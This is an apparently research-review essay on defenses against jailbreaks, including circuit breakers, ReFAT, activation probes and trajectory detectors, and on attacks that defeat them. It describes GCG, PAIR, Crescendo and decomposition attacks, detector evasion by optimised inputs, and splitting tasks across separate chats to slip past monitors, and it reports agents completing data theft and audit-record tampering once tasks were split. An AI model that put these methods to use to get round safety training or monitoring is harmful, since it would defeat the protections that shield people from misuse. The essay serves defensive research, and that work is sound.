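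The weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned are necessary for harmful output in the sense that removing them greatly reduces it. They aren't sufficient, because a model that keeps only these weights collapses. Writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, factual knowledge and planning, which harmless answers use as well. The weights are therefore a bottleneck in a larger process, and they are necessary only in the model as it was before any further training. When the researchers fine-tuned the pruned models on a few harmful examples, harmful answers largely returned, although some copied the form of a harmful answer without useful content. The pruning had left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

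### The role of alignment training

The bottleneck may not exist in every model. Orgad and colleagues pruned increasing shares of the weights and compared the fall in harmfulness with the loss of accuracy on trivia questions. In models with alignment training (here, training to refuse harmful requests and prefer safe answers), harmfulness fell steeply before accuracy fell much. In the corresponding pretrained models, reducing harmfulness lowered accuracy more. Refusal training seems to rearrange a model's internals more than its behavior suggests, even if it looks superficial from the outside, as Qi and colleagues argued.

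OLMo-3-7B's developers published versions from many stages of training, so the researchers could follow the change over time. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers ablated refusal. From direct preference optimization (DPO) onward, pruning impaired harmful production itself. The separation was also stronger in larger models.

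More training of any kind might have the same effect, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to rule out without a controlled experiment. They cite Mistral-7B-Instruct as evidence against it. That model was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit alignment training, and it showed no separation once refusal was gone.

Representation rerouting, the circuit-breaker method, lowered attack success on Zou and colleagues' version of Mistral-7B-Instruct by nearly the same proportion as on Llama-3. If Orgad and colleagues tested a comparable version, the method doesn't need a model that already has a bottleneck. Its training may create a separation where none existed. It may instead work by recognizing harmful text, in which case a defender can't count on the broad transfer that Orgad and colleagues found.

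### Why circuit breakers still depend on the training category

Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on individual categories of harm. On average across six attacks, each model protected well only against harms in or close to the category it was trained on. If harms share so many internal mechanisms, training on one category should protect against all of them.

Zou and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues may disagree partly because they report transfer differently. Orgad and colleagues give the percentage by which harmfulness falls. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 is a reduction of more than 60%, which looks like strong transfer, but the same model would look poorly protected in a table of remaining success rates. The training text also differs. In Zou and colleagues' test, the broad category that protected better than cybercrime probably contains some text that resembles the test categories,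 whereas Orgad and colleagues removed such overlaps.

The methods also differ in what they can learn from a narrow sample. The rerouting loss acts on the entire activation, which contains the topic and the category residual as well as any harm signal that all categories share. If the harmful text is all about hacking and the retain set is mostly everyday conversation, the adapters can lower both losses by learning to disrupt text about hacking, without finding the shared machinery. As in the example with fraud and weapons, some protection carries over because the activations share a component, but that protection shrinks as the categories become less similar. On this account, harms can share the machinery that produces them while differing in how the model recognizes them, and circuit breakers trained on one category act on a mixture of both.

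If that is right, the choice of harmless text matters as much as the number of harms in the sample. With ordinary computer-security questions in the retain set, the topic of hacking alone would be a poor guide to what the model should disrupt, and harmfulness would be a better one. Park and colleagues' matched pairs would work well here because they hold the topic fixed.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared how far training on one kind of harm carries over to other kinds under different methods. The training data were pairs of safe and unsafe answers about cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity, plus a general set, with 1,500 pairs of each kind (787 for cybercrime). One method fitted a linear probe to the activations and added the probe's direction to them as the model generated text. The other main method was DPO, which has no loss on the activations.

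Steering with category-specific probes transferred poorly and sometimes made the model less safe on general harms. This is only weak evidence that each harm has its own direction, because the steering hardly worked even with probes trained on general data. In Guan and colleagues' main comparison, which used those general probes, one jailbreak succeeded 28.8% of the time without steering and 28.9% with it.

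DPO lowered the same rate to 1.7%, and it also transferred best between kinds of harm, especially from a single domain to general safety. So methods that don't act on activations can also give broad protection from narrow examples. But DPO may transfer well because of refusal, which Zhao and colleagues found to be very similar across categories. Guan and colleagues tested transfer with an attack that tries to suppress refusal through instructions, without removing it from the activations.

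Ablating refusal as Orgad and colleagues do would test both approaches more rigorously. A researcher could train one model with DPO and another with circuit breakers on the same single category of harm, ablate refusal in both, and measure what they still write about the other categories. If the protection from circuit breakers survives but the protection from DPO doesn't, circuit-breaker training has changed the shared mechanism that produces harmful output. If neither protection survives, both methods have mostly taught the model to refuse more widely.

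## Do different attacks lead to the same internal state?

A developer whose training text covers every category of harm must still account for the variety of attacks. Premise 3 of the argument for representation-level training is that every attack that works on the original model puts it in the same set of internal states, $R$.

Different attacks could lead to the same internal state early, while the model reads the request, or late, once it starts to write the harmful answer. Late convergence is enough for circuit breakers. A defense that strengthens refusal needs the attacks to have something in common before the model starts to answer. Most studies have measured activations at the end of the request, so they are more relevant to defenses that strengthen refusal.

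### Leaving the same state

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests, using four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type $j$ that worked well, they computed a jailbreak vector from the activations at the last token of the request:

$$v_j = \text{mean}\big(h_{\text{with } j} - h_{\text{plain}}\big)$$

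The cosine similarity between the vectors for different attack types was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. This held even for types that have no wording in common, such as role-play and the meaningless strings that GCG produces.

They then took 20 successful examples of each type and subtracted one jailbreak vector from the activations at every token. The average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the rate at 57% to 71%. Subtracting the GCG vector made every example fail in all three models for which they built one.

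The cosine similarities between jailbreak vectors are weaker evidence of convergence than they appear. Each vector is calculated by subtracting the activations of the same plain requests, so any two vectors share a component even if the attacks lead to unrelated states. Suppose plain requests lead to the state $(1,0,0)$, attack A to $(0,1,0)$ and attack B to $(0,0,1)$. The two attacked states are at right angles, but the jailbreak vectors are $(-1,1,0)$ and $(-1,0,1)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.5.

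The subtraction experiment is better evidence because it changed the models' behavior, but it has a similar limit. In the example, subtracting A's vector from B's state gives $(1,-1,1)$, which restores the first number to its value for a plain request. The model refuses plain harmful requests, so it may refuse this one too, even though A and B lead to different states. Ball and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence that jailbreaks move the model away from a common state than that they move it into one.

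Refusal is the obvious candidate for what the attacks leave behind. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks against Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. All four attacks shifted the activations away from the refusal direction, far more than chance would explain. The researchers then restored the refusal signal during successful attacks:

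$$h' = h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r + c\,\hat r$$

where $c$ is the average value of $\hat r\cdot h$ for the same requests without an attack. If $\hat r = (1,0)$ and $c = 3$, an attacked state of $(1,4)$ becomes $(3,4)$. This stopped nearly all the attacks without a noticeable loss in the quality of the text.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the attacks share a universal mechanism, but their experiments can't establish this. They included only successful attacks, and an attack succeeds only if the model doesn't refuse, so we would expect a weaker refusal signal. Restoring the signal might also block attacks that work in some other way, since Arditi and colleagues made models refuse even harmless requests by adding the refusal direction. Defenders can still use the result even if the mechanism isn't universal, because it gives them a single place to resist four very different attacks.

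### Training with the refusal signal removed

Yu and colleagues built a defense on this finding. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) removes the refusal direction while the model reads a harmful request and trains it to refuse anyway. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $y$ a refusal, $H$ the activations at all layers and $R_{\text{ref}}$ the refusal directions for those layers. The loss is

$$L = -p\,\log P(y\mid H - R_{\text{ref}}) - (1-p)\,\log P(y\mid H) + L_{\text{useful}}$$

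where $p$ is the share of cases in which training removes the direction, and $L_{\text{useful}}$ is the ordinary loss on harmless requests. The model has to find other signs that the request is harmful, so an attack that suppresses the main refusal signal should no longer be enough. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

Every four steps, the training program recomputes the directions by subtracting the average activations on 32 harmless requests from those on 32 harmful ones. If the model starts to rely on a different direction, the next calculation may pick it up. Computing the directions this way also means ReFAT needs little computation. Each training step takes an average of 1.5 forward passes through the network and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for LAT and for continuous adversarial training on embeddings.

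The fairest comparison is with ordinary refusal training on the same data. These are the attack success rates with ordinary refusal training and with ReFAT, averaged over three judges:

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.9% → 7.6% | 13.5% → 5.8% | 5.1% → 5.2% |
| GCG | 28.3% → 13.3% | 57.5% → 16.6% | 54.7% → 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.1% → 11.5% | 43.4% → 21.8% | 29.5% → 8.8% |
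| AutoDAN | 1.5% → 0.9% | 50.1% → 28.5% | 11.8% → 6.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 7.2% → 5.5% | 15.3% → 6.5% | 9.9% → 9.9% |
| Refusal direction removed | 50.8% → 10.4% | 70.0% → 21.1% | 44.2% → 18.8% |

The last row is the change that ReFAT trains against, so only the four attacks above it are held out. GCG and PAIR both succeeded much less often on all three models. Training against one internal change therefore helped against both attacks, whereas R2D2, which trained on GCG strings, had given much less protection against PAIR. ReFAT's models answered held-out harmless requests from XSTest about as often as the models with ordinary refusal training, so extra caution probably doesn't explain the drop in successful attacks.

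ReFAT did not beat the other methods in every test. On Llama-3, GCG succeeded 13.3% of the time with ReFAT and 9.1% with LAT, while PAIR succeeded 11.5% with ReFAT and 20.7% with LAT. Yu and colleagues used a LAT model that its developers had already released, so the two models differed in training data as well as method.

GCG attacks that still worked against the ReFAT version of Llama-3 often made the model switch to another language or to colloquial English that is rare in the training text. Yu and colleagues suspect their harmless requests were too uniform to reveal the relevant refusal signals, and suggest computing the directions from more varied text. If they are right, ReFAT still needs text that covers the ways people write, even though it doesn't need a list of attacks.

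The method also removes only one direction per layer at a time. Yu and colleagues say this approximates the worst change an attacker could make to the activations, but they compared it with only 99 random directions per request. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a gradient search could probably find a worse change.

### Converging while writing the answer

ReFAT's success shows that several attacks get past refusal in a similar way. Circuit breakers depend on what happens when the model then produces the harmful text. The best evidence about this stage comes from Zou and colleagues' harmfulness probes, which cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3 by more than 70%.

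Zou and colleagues trained the probes on activations from the same harmful and harmless text that they used for representation rerouting, with no attacks in it. They set the threshold so that the probes would interrupt harmless conversations about as often as the rerouted model refused them. The results for the separate attacks were:

| Condition | Llama-3, no probe | Linear | Neural | Mistral, no probe | Linear | Neural |
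|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.4% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 57.8% | 16.6% | 12.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 8.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 77.4% | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| TAP-Transfer | 17.4% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 85.8% | 27.5% | 26.2% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 88.7% | 18.0% | 14.6% |
| Optimized input embeddings | 80.4% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 92.1% | 16.3% | 13.0% |

Optimized embeddings and human-written jailbreaks have little in common as inputs. Yet linear probes trained on neither stopped about four fifths of the otherwise successful attacks of each kind on Llama-3, and at least as large a share on Mistral. Most of these attacks must therefore have led to internal states that the probes could detect.

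The probes did worst on plain requests to Llama-3 and on TAP-Transfer, which rewords the request. When a safety-trained model answers a plain request, the request may be mild or ambiguous, and answers to reworded requests may be milder. Either would make the activations more like those for harmless text. If so, the exceptions to convergence are less harmful on average, but the success rates don't measure how harmful the answers were.

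Activations may also converge at this stage because the answers share many words. Two sets of instructions for the same fraud would produce similar activations even in a model that had no representation of harmfulness. This doesn't matter for a defense as long as harmful answers keep resembling the training text. But it makes the probes' success weak evidence that the model has to represent an answer as harmful to write it.

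### Differences between attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found much less in common among attacks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected answers from five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. HarmBench's classifier judged which attacks had succeeded. They then trained probes to predict success from the activation at the last token of the prompt, whereas Zou and colleagues' probes recognize harmful text in the answer.

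When the training data included every attack method, probes that averaged the activations over all layers were more than 80% accurate at predicting whether an attack would succeed on three models, and at least 70% accurate on the other two. To test whether probes transfer to unseen attacks, Kirch and colleagues held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn and trained probes on the other nine. Average accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70%. Individual probes often did worse than guessing, and only a few exceeded 80%. Both linear and nonlinear probes transferred poorly, except on Ministral-8B, a model without explicit safety training, where all kinds of probe did better.

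Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, though they don't rule out a shared feature that their probes couldn't detect. Their test may also understate what the attacks share. A probe trained on several attacks can partly predict success by identifying which attack was used, since some work far more often than others. When every test prompt uses the same attack, the probe must instead predict which requests that attack will work on, and a change the attack makes to all of them doesn't help separate successes from failures. Attacks could therefore share a mechanism, as Yu and colleagues claim, even if the probes fail to transfer.

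The probes on Llama-3.2-3B also had few successful examples to learn from. The median attack succeeded on 2% of the requests, or about six out of 300, and the best attack succeeded on 14%. On Ministral, the median was 26% and the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the probes may have transferred better there because they had more data. But the probes transferred poorly on Qwen2.5-7B too, where the median was 10% and the best attack exceeded 60%, so a lack of data probably isn't the whole explanation.

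By using the nonlinear probes to adjust activations, Kirch and colleagues could make models comply with harmful requests more or less often. They tested this on 100 requests with no jailbreak, so at least some of what the probes learned from attacks also affects behavior without one.

Ball and colleagues also found evidence of differences. They measured how strongly each jailbreak reduced a harmfulness signal at the end of the request. Most successful jailbreaks reduced it, but the two types that reduced it most were not the most successful. One role-play jailbreak reduced it relatively little in Qwen1.5-14B but succeeded on 96.9% of requests. In MPT-7B, jailbreaks generally had much less effect on the signal.

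Ball and colleagues suggest that some jailbreaks work even though the model recognizes the harm, because it fails to act on that recognition or prioritizes following instructions. Their measurement also mixes harmfulness with refusal, because they took it at the end-of-instruction marker, where Zhao and colleagues later found that activations mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. Averaging over all the tokens of the request should reduce this problem, and it gave a similar but generally weaker pattern.

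### Attackers who target the detector

All the attacks so far were designed to get an answer, not to hide the model's internal state. Even if they all lead to the same internal state, attacks designed to avoid that state may not.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four earlier detectors that read a model's activations or gradients. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 5% of harmless prompts. The attacker had full access to the model and the detector, and searched for text that would both obtain a harmful answer and avoid detection. The detectors caught between 0% and 28% of these attacks on Llama-2-7B, and none on Vicuna-7B. So detectors that clearly separated harmless prompts from ordinary jailbreaks gave little protection against an attacker with full access to them.

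Their own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), follows a prompt through the whole network instead of looking for a fixed direction or region. It stores the activations of 800 harmful prompts and 800 harmless ones, including some harmless ones that sound alarming. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 from nearest to farthest from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If 30 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, for example, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 31. MTK flags the new prompt if its sequence of averages across the layers is unusual for a harmless prompt.

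Jailbreaks tended to start near the harmful prompts and move toward the harmless ones in later layers. MTK, an outlier detector, needs no jailbreaks for training, and its average AUC over ten kinds of attack was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four models. This shows that all ten attacks produce unusual trajectories, but each could be unusual in a different way. A representation-level defense that trains on particular harmful states needs different attacks to lead to those same states.

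When attackers targeted MTK itself, it still detected 76% of attacks on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. Attacks both succeeded and escaped detection on 17% of requests to Llama-2 and 13% to Vicuna, compared with an average of 60% and 88% for the earlier detectors.

The comparison probably favors MTK because its score uses ranks, which change in jumps that a gradient search can't follow. The attackers had to optimize a substitute for that score, but they could optimize the other detectors' scores more directly. Zhang and colleagues tried three substitutes at nine settings each, and none raised the share of successful, undetected attacks above 19%. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep the activations close to those of harmless prompts throughout the network.

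MTK's performance also depends on how many false alarms a developer can accept. With false alarms on one in 1,000 harmless prompts, it caught only 19% of ordinary GCG attacks, which were not designed to evade it.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the separation can fail completely. Deliberately optimized inputs produced harmful output while harmfulness probes detected nothing unusual, although evading the probes reduced output quality on a harder task.

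### From common to necessary

The argument that shaping representations would stop all attacks holds only if the model can't give a harmful answer without entering $R$. Experiments with ordinary jailbreaks can show only that the attacks people have found so far usually put the model in $R$.

Suppose researchers drew 35 attack types at random from all the possible ones and found that every one led into $R$. Up to about 8% of all types could still be exceptions, and an attacker needs to find only one. If 8% were exceptions, a sample of 35 would miss all of them about one time in 20 ($0.92^{35}\approx 0.05$).

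Real attacks aren't a random sample of possible attacks either. People developed most of them against models whose main defense was refusal, and stopped searching when something worked, so it's unsurprising that many attacks suppress refusal. If every customer who tricked the bookshop's assistant did it by convincing the assistant that the question wasn't about a spoiler, this may only mean that nobody needed another trick, and customers will have a reason to look for one once the shop fixes that weakness.

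To test whether $R$ is necessary, a researcher has to disable it and then search hard for harmful answers. The attacks that succeeded on every request against circuit breakers come close to this test, but they don't settle the question. Representation rerouting may have disabled $R$ only partly, so that the harmful answers still depended on it, or the answers may have come from states outside $R$. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing the activations during the successful attacks with the original model's activations on the same answers. If the attacks restored the old states, better training on those states might stop them, but if they produced new ones, the developer would need to find and disable those as well.

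## Can a model give harmful help without representing it as harmful?

Circuit breakers work only if the model's activations on a harmful answer differ from its activations on harmless ones. An attacker can remove that difference in two ways. In context manipulation, the final answer is harmful, but the conversation before it leads the model to process it as harmless. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless and combines the answers, so no single answer has to be harmful.

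Suppose the bookshop sells a detective novel with six suspects. One customer uses context manipulation, chatting with the assistant about how mystery writers plant clues until it names the murderer as an example of good plotting. Another customer opens six separate chats, asks in each whether a different suspect appears in the sequel, and learns that five of them do. The assistant has not told this customer the ending, but the customer can now work it out.

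Better training might have prevented the spoiler the assistant gave in the chat about clues. It's much less clear what training should change for the chats about the sequel, because the assistant gave six answers there that any customer might reasonably want.

### The same answer after different conversations

Crescendo is a multi-turn jailbreak that needs only a chat window. The attacker starts with questions that look harmless and builds on the model's replies until the model gives an answer it would normally refuse. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested Crescendo on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the circuit-breaker version of the same model, running 20 automated attacks on each of ten harmful objectives. One language model played the attacker, with up to ten turns and ten chances to back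 up and try again, and another scored the results.

Circuit breakers reduced Crescendo's success rate from 64.2% to 54.2%, or by about a sixth. In Zou and colleagues' single-turn tests, they reduced the average success rate on Llama-3 by nine tenths. The 54.2% is close to the 51.7% that Li and colleagues' human testers achieved.

The attack success rate against the circuit-breaker model ranged from 7.1% to 94.4% across objectives. Circuit breakers seemed to have opposite effects on two objectives about weapons. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for one and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for the other. The results for single objectives are imprecise, though, because each had only 20 attacks and some apparently went unscored. If the researchers had scored all 20, each success rate would be a multiple of 5%, but 18 of the 20 reported rates are not.

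The overall rate also depends on how long the attacker may search and who judges the result. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, under equal limits on turns and retries. Some attacks lost much of their advantage when they could search less, and changing the judge substantially changed the measured success rates. The researchers also combined parts of Crescendo with parts of another attack, and the result beat both on 19 of 21 models, so the 54.2% is not an upper limit on what multi-turn attacks can achieve.

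Bullwinkel and colleagues then looked inside the models. Because the automatic scorer sometimes disagreed with their definition of success, they carried out five successful attacks by hand. They kept the final harmful answer fixed and changed how much of the conversation came before it. If $p_i$ is the user's message in turn $i$ and $r_i$ is the model's reply, the model read the last $k$ of the $n$ turns:

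$$p_{n-k+1},\, r_{n-k+1},\, \ldots,\, p_n,\, r_n$$

The researchers recorded activations only on the tokens of $r_n$. The model's input was the final exchange when $k = 1$ and the whole conversation when $k = n$. The words of $r_n$ were the same for every $k$, so any change in their activations came from the context.

The researchers trained a small neural network for each model as a probe to interpret its activations. For training, they used 4,800 single-turn examples, half from Zou and colleagues' harmful text and half from the retain set. On held-out data of the same kind, the probes' accuracy was 0.997 for the original model and 0.999 for the circuit-breaker model. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers appear to have split the data by token, which would put tokens from the same answer in both the training and test sets.

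As the researchers added turns, the probes for both models tended to class fewer tokens of the same answer as harmful. Most of the drop usually came with the second turn. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the probes classed many more tokens as harmful. One of the five conversations, about a firearm, didn't show the sharp early drop. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the harmful text used to train the circuit breakers may not have covered that subject.

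This result weakens the hope that different attacks lead to similar internal states once the model starts to write the harmful answer. In these conversations, the model processed an entire harmful answer, but its activations on most of it resembled those on harmless text. So the words of an answer alone don't determine whether the model enters the states that circuit breakers disrupt.

### Framing or length?

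Two further experiments tested which parts of the conversation mattered. In one, the researchers put the whole history, including the model's earlier replies, into a single user message. The probes gave nearly the same results as before, and four of the five conversations still worked as jailbreaks against the circuit-breaker model. The model again refused the fifth, which was about a firearm. This isn't a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's replies. But it shows that the context attackers usually build up over multiple turns has much the same effect on the defense when it arrives all at once.

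In the other experiment, the researchers blocked attention between the final answer and the model's earlier replies, so that the answer could not draw on them. The probes then classed more of the answer as harmful in some conversations, but little changed in others. This suggests that in those others, the user's messages were the main reason the probes had not classed more of the answer as harmful.

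Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that Crescendo succeeds because no message contains an explicitly harmful request. The model therefore stays in harmless states from turn to turn, and by the end it has the context it needs to write the harmful answer.

The probes might instead be reacting to the length of the input. They were trained on single exchanges, and their readings dropped most sharply when the input grew beyond a single exchange. The single-message experiment rules out the markup between turns as the cause, but that message was as long as the conversation. A useful control would be to precede the same answer with an equally long conversation about an unrelated, harmless topic. If the probes still classed the answer as harmless, length would be the better explanation. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect some difference other than harmfulness.

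The circuit-breaker model wrote all five answers without breaking down, which gives the researchers' explanation some support. However, the researchers chose these conversations because they worked against that model, so its activations were almost certain to look harmless. The same trend in the original model is better evidence, though five conversations and one type of attack can't show how common the effect is.

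The fix depends on which of the two explanations is right. If length is the problem, adding long conversations to the training text might solve it. If framing is the problem, developers also need training text that covers the many innocent settings in which a harmful answer can appear.

### Harmless answers that add up to harm

Decomposition attacks can work even if the model correctly classifies each of its answers as harmful or harmless. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers an attacker with access to a highly capable model that refuses harmful requests and a much less capable open model that complies more readily. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The attacker gives the difficult part to the capable model and the easy part to the weak one, without jailbreaking either.

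They compared this with using one model for everything. The middle columns of the table give the better of two results for each model, one from asking for the whole task at once and one from splitting it but using the same model throughout:

| Task | Capable model alone | Weak model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | 0.0% (Claude 3 Opus) | 3.3% (Llama 2 70B) | 42.7% |
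| Scripts for hacking | 1.5% (Claude 3 Opus) | 10.8% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | 0.0% (DALL-E 3) | 2.0% (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 30.0% |

Splitting the task hardly helped when the attacker used only one model, so the gain came from combining the different strengths of two models. That gain also grew as either model became more capable. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm without giving a harmful answer. A model protected by a defense like circuit breakers could therefore meet the goal of never producing harmful output and still help an attacker.

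The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 judged the results, because having security experts check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. The weak models are also far behind the open models of 2026. A stronger open model can do more of a harmful task alone, so the capable model adds less. For example, Mistral 7B wrote flawed code 24.3% of the time without help, and adding Claude 3 Opus doubled its success rate. Llama 2 70B's success rate rose about thirteenfold.

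Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much an attacker learns from answers that look harmless. Their attacker was a small language model facing multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. It put simpler questions to a larger model, whose inputs and outputs passed through a safety filter, and used the replies to answer the original question. If the attacker gives the correct option a probability of $p_0$ before the attack and $p_1$ after it, the leakage is

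$$p_1 \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence has grown. Multiplying by $p_1$ makes a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 count more than a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, even though both are ninefold increases. With natural logarithms, going from a one-in-four guess to 81% confidence gives a leakage of 0.95.

This was also the average leakage when Mistral-7B split the biology questions. When it used PAIR to seek a direct answer, the leakage was 0.43. Splitting also triggered the safety filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for PAIR. On chemistry, Mistral-7B's leakage was 0.48 with splitting and 0.32 with PAIR, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With a second attacker, Llama-8B, splitting produced significantly more leakage than PAIR in both subjects.

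Glukhov and colleagues distinguish decomposition attacks from multi-turn jailbreaks such as Crescendo. A multi-turn jailbreak still needs the model to write something forbidden, which an output filter could catch, while a pure decomposition attack involves no forbidden output.

### Newer benchmarks

Most tests of harmful requests measure decomposition poorly, because a weak open model can already answer the questions or a well-defended model doesn't refuse them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test to avoid both problems. They generated 4,800 questions and kept those that safety-trained models refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and that several capable models answered the same way. This left only 50 questions about biology, along with some about cybersecurity.

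An attacker with the weak model Qwen2.5-7B could then call a stronger model up to 12 times per biology question. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
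| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had its largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions directly, splitting did worse than the best jailbreak. We would expect this pattern if better defenses against jailbreaks push attackers toward splitting. But the questions are multiple choice, so some correct answers must be lucky guesses, and choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out a biological attack.

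Decomposition is more serious with agents because they take actions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents on 253 harmful workplace tasks, such as altering audit records or stealing data, in a simulated company with working databases, file storage and messaging. Each agent received the task either as one request or as a series of subtasks, six on average. The researchers cleared the agent's conversation history after every subtask, as if each subtask came from a different account.

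Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given each task whole. When given the tasks in parts, they refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks, and the share of tasks they fully completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Most of the remaining failures were ordinary mistakes in operating the software, so they give little reason to expect more capable agents to fail. A small model with its refusals removed attempted every whole task and completed none, so the attacker needed the agents' abilities.

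Three safety classifiers that saw each subtask in isolation labeled about 97% of the subtasks harmless. However, some of the benchmark's splits hide a harmful step from the agent instead of making it harmless. An agent that inspected the shared files more carefully might notice such a step, so better safety training could probably lower some of these success rates.

Attackers already work this way. Kothamasu and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers divided a cyberattack into phases and subtasks for Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

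### Why no definition of a harmful answer is enough

A developer who wants to block harmful outputs has to define which outputs are harmful. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that finding a good definition is the real difficulty in stopping jailbreaks. They tested defenses with a deliberately simple definition: an output was unsafe if it contained the word "purple." Defenses that fine-tuned the model or processed its input failed to enforce even this rule, while a filter that searched each output for the word enforced it perfectly. They argued that checking outputs is already a strong defense if the developer has a good definition, and that no defense can succeed without one.

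Decomposition shows that a definition of harm covering one output at a time will always miss some harmful help. Whether an answer contributes to harm can depend on who receives it and what else that person has, and the answer contains neither fact. Suppose a student and an attacker each open a new chat and send the same request for ordinary code. The model computes the same activations for both, so a probe, an output filter or a circuit breaker can block the attacker only by blocking the student as well.

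More training or better interpretability can't remove this limit, because a model that represents such a request as harmless is representing it correctly. When Brown and colleagues plotted activations from Llama-3-8B, jailbreak prompts lay near questions that models refuse, while most subquestions lay near questions that models readily answer. Splitting a question more finely made the parts look more harmless. The plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so it is only rough evidence, but it is consistent with the trouble classifiers had. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, distinguished subquestions of refused questions from subquestions of permitted ones with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. Fine-tuning it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76. For ordinary jailbreak prompts, the same training raised it from 0.71 to 0.89.

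A developer could instead limit how much any user can learn. Glukhov and colleagues analyze a mechanism that sometimes returns an empty reply. To keep the expected leakage of a single answer below $\varepsilon$, it returns the real answer with probability

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{I_{\max}},\, 1\right)$$

where $I_{\max}$ is the largest expected leakage from any one answer. If answers leak independently, $k$ of them leak at most $k\varepsilon$. So if one answer can leak up to 1 and the developer wants a total below 0.5 over ten questions, $\varepsilon$ has to be 0.05, and users get a real answer only one time in 20. The developer could restrict the mechanism to sensitive subjects, but within those subjects honest users lose as much as attackers do. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general limit on how useful a model can be under any mechanism that bounds leakage in this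 way. These are worst-case guarantees, and a developer who accepted a weaker one could answer more often.

### Training on whole conversations

Training on longer conversations can help against context manipulation, where the harmful answer still appears in the text. When Lu and colleagues added multi-turn harmful text to circuit-breaker training, Crescendo's success rate fell by more than half, even though the text came from data for a different attack. This suggests the gap Bullwinkel and colleagues found comes partly from a lack of conversations in the training text. But the added text also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

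Another option is a separate monitor that reads the whole conversation. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such monitors, including one that looks for the reply that would complete a harmful task. These monitors have worked when they could see the full history of the answers the attacker combined. An attacker can avoid them by opening a new chat for each part of the task, so developers also need a way to connect separate chats.

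### Tracking accounts

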